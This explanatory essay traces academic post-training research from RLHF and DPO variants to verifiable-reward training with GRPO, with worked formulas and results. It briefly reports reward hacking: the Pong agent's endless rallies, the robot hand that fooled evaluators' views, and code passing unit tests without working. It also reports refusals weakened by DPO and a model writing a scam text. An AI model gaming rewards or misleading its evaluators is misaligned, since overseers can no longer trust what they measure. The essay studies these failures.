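# The academic move from preference optimization to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after DeepSeek-R1

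## Preference training, verifiable rewards and the two meanings of alignment

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many university researchers took up one kind of post-training, in which people or other AI systems compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer. Most of these researchers called the work alignment. From late 2024, and especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, attention moved to another kind of post-training, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

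### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first pretrained on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), learning to predict the next one. The resulting model completes text rather than answering questions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then adds the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A post-trained model names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

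Instruction tuning is the usual next step. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. OpenAI used about 13,000 such prompts, with answers written by hired contractors, for InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The method is cheap and achieves a lot, but the model learns by imitation, so somebody has to be able to write a good answer for it to imitate.

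Reward-based training drops that requirement. The model writes its own answers, each answer receives a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Preference training and training with verifiable rewards differ in where the score comes from.

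### Reward models and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from human judgments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. So raters choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, and developers use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, which can score any answer.

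The bridge from verdicts to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each answer a positive strength p, and suppose that the chance of A beating B is A's share of the total:

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

A neural network naturally puts out numbers that can also be negative, so write each strength as e^r, where r is the reward. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

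P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts: add ten to every reward and no prediction changes. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings likewise predicts who will win.

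Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the preferences in its training data. For each pair of answers, the loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

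In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The preference data is also noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on about 70% of the time, which is close to the best one could hope for given that much disagreement. The formula also puts everything on one scale, so if half the raters love an answer and half hate it, the formula treats the result as a near tie.

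Training a policy to score as high as possible on a reward model goes wrong because the reward model has learned from answers much like those the policy gave at the start, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from them. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong using comparisons gathered only at the beginning of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

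Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity they maximize is, in its main part,

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

Here π is the policy being trained and π_start is the model after instruction tuning. If the policy becomes ten times as likely to give an answer as it was at the start, the penalty for that answer is 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to π_start and leaves less room for reward hacking.

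### A poem and a sum

Lambert's slides include a prompt for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. If a model writes two poems in response, no program can determine which is better, and careful readers may well disagree. A rater therefore has to compare them, and a reward model has to generalize from many such comparisons.

If a model is asked for 17 × 24, a program can find the last number in its answer, compare it with 408 and return 1 or 0. Such a program is called a verifier, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's output as the reward. For a programming task, the verifier runs unit tests, which are small checks that the code returns the right output for given inputs. RLVR needs no human raters or trained reward model.

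Lambert describes the reward in RLHF as a learned proxy and the reward in RLVR as exact. That is reasonable for arithmetic but overstates the case for code, since unit tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down, and a program can pass them all without doing its job. A model can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. Lambert sees the main difficulty of RLVR as generalization, or whether what a model learns on checkable tasks carries over to others.

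Much of the training method stays the same when the source of reward changes. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, needs a numerical score for each answer, which can come from either a reward model or a verifier. Preference training does not have to involve reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The term "preference optimization" covers both DPO and RLHF. The best-known products of RLVR are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

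### Two senses of one word

In its narrow sense, *alignment* means making a model's answers match what users or raters prefer. In its broad sense, it means making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems too capable for people to check easily.

The broad sense owes much to Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper. His *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano considered this definition narrow because it leaves out the question of what is right to want. It is broader than the other sense because it concerns the motives of powerful systems, and motives cannot be judged from a single answer.

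A system can be aligned in one sense but not the other, as two cases show. Christiano imagines an assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner prefers them to oranges. By the 2018 definition the assistant is aligned but mistaken, though a rater comparing fruit would mark it down. The opposite happened in an experiment described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. Evaluators rated the robot well even though it wasn't doing what they wanted. The researchers fixed the problem by adding lines to the picture to help people judge depth, but this kind of fix depends on someone noticing the problem.

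In machine learning the narrow sense is now common. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the alignment problem in technical terms as fine-tuning or adjusting a base model. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, use the word for post-training with human and AI feedback. Some writers switch from one sense to the other within a paragraph. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, quotes Christiano's definition and then formalizes alignment as preserving a person's preference ordering over actions, which leaves out the word "trying" from his definition.

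### How RLHF came to carry both

The slippage goes back to how the method's inventors explained its purpose. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, began their paper with an engineering problem. Reinforcement learning had succeeded where the goal was easy to write down, as in a game with a score, but many useful tasks have goals that are hard to write down. They wrote that overcoming this limit would greatly expand what the technique could do. They then tied the same difficulty to safety. A simple reward function for cleaning a table might produce behaviour that scores well on the function without doing what the person wants, and they saw this problem as the root of then-recent worries about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems.

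In their showpiece, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of clips one or two seconds long, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a reward function by hand took the researchers two hours and produced an uglier flip. Both companies emphasised safety in their announcements. OpenAI presented the work as a step towards safe AI, and DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behaviour. The paper ended with the hope that powerful systems would one day serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". That is alignment in the broad sense, though all the experiments were on Atari games and simulated robots.

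Five years later Ouyang and colleagues, again including Christiano and Jan Leike, applied the method to a commercial language model as a project of OpenAI's alignment team. They conceded that the definition of alignment had been "a vague and confusing topic" and defined it as acting in accordance with the user's intentions. Intentions are hard to measure, so the contractors judged what a user had probably meant, and the main measure was how often they preferred one model's output to another's. The gains on this measure were large. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times bigger.

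Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values at large. During training, they prioritized helpfulness to the user over harmlessness when the two conflicted. They also acknowledged that their approach did not directly address the problems specific to superhuman systems. They argued that it was still more widely relevant because several proposals for aligning such systems use RLHF as a building block, and because researchers learn from work on real products what works and what fails.

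That argument is reasonable, but the resulting technique would appeal to anyone selling a chatbot, whatever they thought about superhuman AI. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model. In a footnote, they distinguished their work from ordinary fine-tuning on human data by its purpose. Other companies wanted a model that performed well on a specific use, whereas they wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose systems. If purpose is what separates alignment research from ordinary fine-tuning, a researcher's method cannot show which of the two they are doing.

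### Who counts as academic

Academic research here means research by people who work or study at universities. Papers written jointly with companies are harder to classify. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) puts the share of conference papers with industry collaboration at around 25% in its general AI category. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that joint papers appeared among AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 at roughly a quarter to a third of the rate expected if authors mixed at random.

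Researchers have counted such papers under different rules, which affect the totals. Strauss and colleagues credit each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Under that rule, the generative AI output of six leading American universities falls from 6,104 papers to 3,578, partly because of company co-authors and partly because of authors at other institutions. Epoch AI, a research group whose data appear in Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, counts a model as a joint effort only if academia and industry each supplied at least 30% of the authors.

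*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that about 80% of joint papers at leading conferences have had an academic first author since 2012. This suggests that university researchers do most of the writing, but it is weaker evidence of who chose the topic or paid for the computers. Non-profit institutes are also hard to classify. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) groups them with universities as non-industry, which would put the Allen Institute for AI, whose Tülu 3 project gave RLVR its name, on the academic side. However, the institute trains and releases its own models, and in that respect it resembles a company laboratory more than a university department.

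University researchers may have worked on preferences because they cared about alignment or because the leading companies were doing it. Their use of the word "alignment" alone cannot show which, because their papers used it in both periods and in both senses. What they worked on after the companies changed methods is better evidence.

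## 2023 to 2024: preference optimization becomes a university research field

RLHF as OpenAI practised it was hard for university groups to copy. It needs a reward model, and the policy generates new answers throughout training, which is slow. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is also often unstable and needs a lot of tuning. In May 2023, six Stanford researchers published a method that avoids nearly all of these problems. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that minimizing a single loss on a fixed set of comparisons leads to the same optimal policy as RLHF under the usual assumptions. Groups at Stanford, Princeton, the University of Washington and KAIST in South Korea were soon using DPO, modifying it and looking for its faults.

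### From the RLHF objective to one loss

The derivation has four steps. It starts from the penalized reward that RLHF maximizes, averaged over prompts and the policy's answers:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_start)

Papers on DPO call π_start the reference model.

The next step is to find the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible. For any fixed reward there is an exact answer:

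π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, each with a starting probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 0.5, the factors are e² (about 7.4) and 1, so the best policy gives the first answer 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty is so weak that the best policy gives it more than 99.99% of the time.

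Rewriting the objective in terms of this policy, π*, shows why it is the best one. For a given prompt, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so the objective is highest there. The formula is of little direct use because, for a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write.

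The trick is to turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the third step:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_start(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Every policy therefore implies a reward. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The subtitle of the DPO paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to this implied reward.

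Finally, put this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where only the difference between two rewards counts. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the intractable term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is the DPO loss for a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

−log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_start(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_start(y_l | x) ) ] )

This is the loss for training a reward model, with log-ratios where the scores used to be. Minimizing it trains the policy directly.

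### Same loss, different outcome

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of a chosen answer by 2, making it about seven times as likely, and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69.

If the two log-ratios are instead −1 and −6, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss is again 0.47, but the policy has become less likely to give the answer that the rater chose. That answer's probability has dropped to 37% of its starting value, and the rejected answer's has dropped to about 0.25%. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to one, some other answer must have become more likely, and it may be one that no rater saw.

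Several groups noticed that chosen answers often lose probability under DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues at Princeton named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and examined where the lost probability goes. In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked it to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. When they taught OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that gained. The result was less severe when they taught Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No". "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to other spellings of the same word.

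Razin and colleagues explain this through the vectors that a model stores for each token. A DPO step on such a pair favours tokens whose vectors point the same way as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share, and the remainder can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal states. They sorted pairs by this score into groups of 512 and trained models on each group. The more similar the pairs in a group were, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

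This effect could seriously weaken safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and the researchers marked refusals as preferred. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the fall. Adding an instruction-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

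Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction following, because DPO had a good record there. The neighbouring answers that gain probability in that setting are probably about as good as the chosen one.

### A few hours on sixteen GPUs

A DPO training step needs only four log-probabilities per pair, those of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so researchers can compute its two log-probabilities in advance. The policy generates no text during training, and the data can come from a dataset that someone else has published. A research group could therefore work on preference training much like any other supervised learning problem.

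No recipe was known to work until October 2023, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, published one. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They instruction-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, then ran DPO with β = 0.1 on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models that GPT-4 had rated. They took the best-rated answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected, so they paid no human raters. Their experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, and they released the code, the data and the models.

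On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama2-Chat 70B, ten times the size and trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. In a shorter comparison, instruction tuning alone scored 6.64, and adding DPO raised the score to 7.00. Adding further instruction tuning on the best-rated UltraFeedback answers instead of DPO lowered the score to 6.19, so DPO's gain came from the contrast with worse answers and not just from seeing good ones. DPO without instruction tuning scored 4.76.

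GPT-4 supplied Zephyr's training preferences and also graded the test, so the comparison with Llama2-Chat is less impressive than it looks. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 rates wordy answers and models distilled from it more highly. They also noted that Zephyr was much worse than commercial models at mathematics and coding.

A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington reused the recipe on larger models in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. Their Tülu 2 models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers were surprised that Zephyr's settings worked at every size. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, DPO raised the win rate from 73.9% to 85.1% for the smallest model and from 86.6% to 95.1%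 for the largest. Knowledge and coding scores hardly changed. However, the largest model's score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, and its average over all the tests fell slightly. The TydiQA drop is perhaps unsurprising, since the researchers had trained on English-heavy chat data and measured success mainly by chat, but it is hard to reconcile with their summary that DPO did not degrade the models' capabilities.

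The 70-billion-parameter run took about seven days on 512 Google TPU cores. DPO needed little compute for a model of Zephyr's size, and academics mostly tested new versions of the method on models that size.

### Four ways to change the loss

Once the recipe was public, a researcher could change one term in the loss, train the same base model on the same data and see whether the chat scores rose. Dozens of variants followed. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, among the best known, each alter a different part of DPO.

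IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) came from Google DeepMind and changes the shape of the loss. Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that RLHF relies on two approximations: that scores can stand in for comparisons, and that a reward model stays accurate on answers unlike those it has seen. DPO does away with the separate reward model but keeps the scores. This matters when one answer wins every comparison in the data. No finite gap in scores makes a win certain, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however far the policy has moved from its starting point. IPO sets a target for the gap instead:

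( log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5. Both cases in the worked example have exactly this gap, so IPO training on that pair would stop there. The 2024 survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement, because its loss still depends only on the gap, and Razin and colleagues found the effect with IPO too.

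KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, at Stanford and the company Contextual AI, argued that comparisons are scarce and expensive, while simple verdicts of good or bad are plentiful. They borrowed from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Write r for an answer's log-ratio and z for the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model, which plays the part of the reference point. With default weights, the loss is

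1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer, and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one

If the policy raises the probability of a good answer by drifting away from the reference model in general, z rises too and the loss barely improves. The curve is also flat at both ends, so answers that the policy already finds very easy or very hard have little influence on training. Limiting the influence of hard answers helps when they are mislabelled but hurts when the model needs to learn from them. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO for models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples.

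Hong, Lee and Thorne at KAIST removed two other parts, the reference model and the separate round of instruction tuning. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with an observation about instruction tuning. When they trained a small model only on chosen answers, the rejected answers became more likely as well, because both were in the same general style and nothing in the loss penalized the worse one. Their method, Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, adds a mild penalty:

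−log P(chosen) − λ · log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) )

P is the answer's average probability per token, and the odds are P / (1 − P). If P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, the instruction-tuning term is 0.69, and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. Hong and colleagues set λ at 0.1 for Mistral, so the penalty adds 0.05 to the loss. The instruction-tuning term directly raises the chosen answer's probability, which should work against likelihood displacement.

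SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) also drops the reference model, for a different reason. DPO rewards an answer for having become likelier, but when the policy writes, what matters is how likely the answer is. If the rejected answer started out 400 times as likely as the chosen one, a gap of 5 between their log-ratios would still leave it nearly three times as likely. The loss in *SimPO* (2024) uses the likelihood itself, averaged over the tokens in the answer:

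−log σ( β · (average log-probability of chosen) − β · (average log-probability of rejected) − γ )

Without the averaging, length would distort the comparison, because each extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. *MDPO* (2025), which builds on SimPO for mathematical reasoning, describes the averaging as a way to prevent long but poor answers. The constant γ sets a margin by which the chosen answer should outscore the rejected one. SimPO also enforces a match between reward and likelihood, and *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) confirms that DPO often violates it.

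### Did the choice of algorithm matter?

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, one of two 2024 papers comparing DPO with PPO, includes an example small enough to check by hand. A prompt has three possible answers. In the preference data, the first is ranked above the second, and the reference model never gives the third. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time still minimizes the DPO loss, because the second answer has zero probability and the loss doesn't depend on the third. This is an extreme case of likelihood displacement. PPO would give the first answer every time, because it maximizes the penalized reward on answers the policy generates, and the penalty for an answer the reference model never gives is infinite.

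*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared models trained by the two methods on a wide variety of datasets and tests, and also varied the reward models and prompts used for PPO. DPO needs less compute, runs faster and is simpler to engineer, but it learns from old answers, whereas PPO learns from answers the current policy has just generated. Comparing them therefore tests the effect of fresh data as well as the loss function. Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier partly separated these effects by running PPO without fresh answers. Instead of using a reward model, they assigned +1 to every chosen answer and −1 to every rejected one. This version did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, though it was sensitive to its settings.

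Comparisons among the direct methods were harder to interpret, because each new paper tended to report that its own method won. Hong and colleagues reported that Mistral trained with ORPO beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.33% to 10.99%, with a standard error of almost a percentage point on each figure. Switching to a cleaned version of the same dataset raised ORPO's score to 12.20%, a bigger gain than changing the algorithm had produced. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' own tests on school mathematics problems, ORPO scored 36.5%, DPO 40.0% and KTO 53.5%.

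The most careful attempt to sort this out came from T-Tech, a company laboratory. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) put eight methods through the same pipeline of instruction tuning followed by preference training on the same fixed pairs. For each method, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates, and kept the best. They added a β to ORPO, which had lacked one, and gave it a separate round of instruction tuning. The table shows how often a GPT judge preferred each method's answers when a 3-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts and when an 8-billion-parameter model took ArenaHard, a test of instruction following.

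| Method | Reddit summaries, win rate (%) | ArenaHard, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 35.6 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 13.5 |

Almost all the methods worked well enough on the summaries. On ArenaHard, the first four methods, which train on the gap between two answers, scored higher than the last four, which push chosen answers up and rejected answers down separately. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same split with Mistral 7B. They suggest that the separate pushes waste some of the model's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which doesn't change their order. The margins of error for the first four methods, about two points either way, overlap.

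The same experiments weakened the case for ORPO's main attraction, its single-stage training. Trained that way, ORPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. With a separate round of instruction tuning, its win rate was 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, the other methods do about as well as DPO or worse. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since SimPO had the highest ArenaHard score with both Mistral and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. They did not test KTO, so its large lead in mathematics remains unexplained.

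These results are good evidence of diminishing returns from new loss functions. Moving from instruction tuning to any preference method raised the ArenaHard score at least fivefold, while moving from DPO to the best later variant added two and a half points. By late 2024, a new loss was unlikely to do much for a model of 3 to 8 billion parameters trained on fixed pairs and tested with a GPT judge. This finding doesn't extend to better data, fresh answers from the policy or larger models, and Gorbatovski and colleagues deliberately left out the first two.

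They also published in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek-R1. Anyone who gave up on DPO variants before then had less evidence to go on, such as ORPO's narrow lead over Zephyr or the conclusion of Ethayarajh and colleagues that no single loss is best everywhere. Researchers also kept publishing on DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) appeared that March, and late 2026 still brought new theory, such as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), and new variants, such as *TLRS-DPO* (2026).

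### What the papers said they were for

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a way to control a model's behaviour. Citing InstructGPT, they wrote that choosing which of a model's abilities to bring out is crucial to building systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable". They said little else about safety and argued mostly that reinforcement learning is computationally demanding and unstable. Their experiments covered the sentiment of generated text, summarization and single-turn dialogue.

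Tunstall and colleagues set safety aside. Their stated goal was a small model "aligned to user intent", and they explained that unaligned models "do not respond well to natural prompts". They focused on helpfulness and said they had not considered whether the model produced harmful outputs or gave illegal advice, although "Harmless" was part of their team's name (Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy). They considered safety important but left it for future work because suitable synthetic data was harder to curate. In an example in their appendix, the finished model wrote a scam text message on request and added a note that it was for educational purposes.

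Ivison and colleagues found that Zephyr's output was toxic 64% of the time on ToxiGen, a test built to elicit hateful text, compared with 0.5% for their own 7-billion-parameter DPO model. Both models were trained on UltraFeedback with the same settings, so DPO by itself does not explain the difference. The two had different base models and instruction data.

Ethayarajh and colleagues listed "helpful, factual, and ethical" among the things that feedback can make a model, and asked their GPT-4 judge to consider harmlessness along with helpfulness and concision. They also made a practical argument for KTO, that cheap feedback makes it easier to "scale alignment in production and rapidly iterate on models". Hong and colleagues mentioned harmful outputs as a reason for preference training, but noted that it had also succeeded at other tasks, such as translation and factual accuracy. They tested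 ORPO chiefly on instruction following and chat. *SimPO* concludes with a claim about performance, that the method "consistently outperforms existing approaches" without exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

Statements like these are imperfect evidence of motive. Introductions follow convention, and a researcher who cares about safety may still report AlpacaEval because reviewers expect it. Still, the choice of tests shows that these researchers, apart from Razin and colleagues, were mainly trying to improve how well a model chats and follows instructions. Gorbatovski and colleagues call this "alignment quality" and measure it as a win rate with a GPT model as judge. In their impact statement, they write that their goal is to advance the field of machine learning and that they see no consequences for society that they need to highlight.

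## 2024 to January 2025: from GRPO and o1 to DeepSeek-R1

While many university groups were modifying DPO, a smaller number of researchers were rewarding language models for correct answers. Some had started before ChatGPT. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). They had a model write out its reasoning on questions with known answers, fine-tuned the model on the attempts that ended in the right answer, and repeated the cycle. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert treats this as an approximation of reinforcement learning.

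Other researchers evaluated the steps of a solution as well as its answer. In May 2023, a team at OpenAI published work on process supervision, in which human raters marked each step of a mathematical solution as right or wrong. A reward model trained on these marks was better at picking a correct solution out of many than one trained only on final answers. Human marking is expensive, so later that year researchers from Peking University, DeepSeek and other institutions automated it with a method called Math-Shepherd. They had a model continue a solution several times from a given step, and gave the step a good mark if the continuations often reached the known answer.

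University researchers were therefore involved early, usually together with a company. According to Lambert, the early methods either did not scale as far as DeepSeek's later did, or improved the model's mathematics and coding but weakened its other abilities.

### February 2024: DeepSeekMath introduces GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The paper's first three authors, from Tsinghua University and Peking University, did the work as interns at DeepSeek. After pretraining that drew on 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text, the model solved 36.2% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Instruction tuning raised the score to 46.8%, and reinforcement learning with a new algorithm, GRPO, raised it to 51.7%. The reinforcement learning used only English questions, but the model's score on CMATH, a Chinese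 school test, also rose from 84.6% to 88.8%.

Reinforcement learning thus added less than instruction tuning had. The algorithm turned out to matter more than the model. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The current policy writes a group of answers, say eight.
2. A verifier or a reward model scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score.
4. It divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
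5. It changes the policy to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, with a limit on how much any one update can gain from doing so.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i, which has reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose a verifier finds two of the eight answers correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65 and that of the others −0.38, so GRPO reinforces a correct answer more strongly when fewer answers in the group are correct.

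If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every difference is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula as written divides zero by zero. Programmers avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as in *AgentMath* (2025), and all the advantages are then zero. Apart from the KL penalty, such a group has no effect on training. The training method in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses a later variant of GRPO, filters out these groups.

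GRPO therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right. If the model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight sampled answers contains a correct one only about 8% of the time. This may help explain why the approach became popular when it did. Lambert cites several sources suggesting that reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with the leading models from about 2024 onwards, because a model needs some ability to begin with.

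The last step uses a device from PPO. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

minus a KL penalty. The clip function holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a correct answer with an advantage of 1.73 contributes at most 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. Once the answer has become 20% more likely, the policy gains nothing by raising its probability further. Likewise, it gains nothing by making a wrong answer less than 80% as likely as before. The policy then writes new answers and the process starts again. In practice, programs usually compute ρ token by token, but every token in an answer has the same advantage.

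### What dropping the value network saves

PPO also compares each answer with an expectation, but a second neural network provides it. This value network, or critic, predicts from a partly written answer how much reward the finished one will earn. It is typically as large as the policy, and developers have to keep it in memory and train it alongside the policy. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, so the only added computation is for generating the extra answers.

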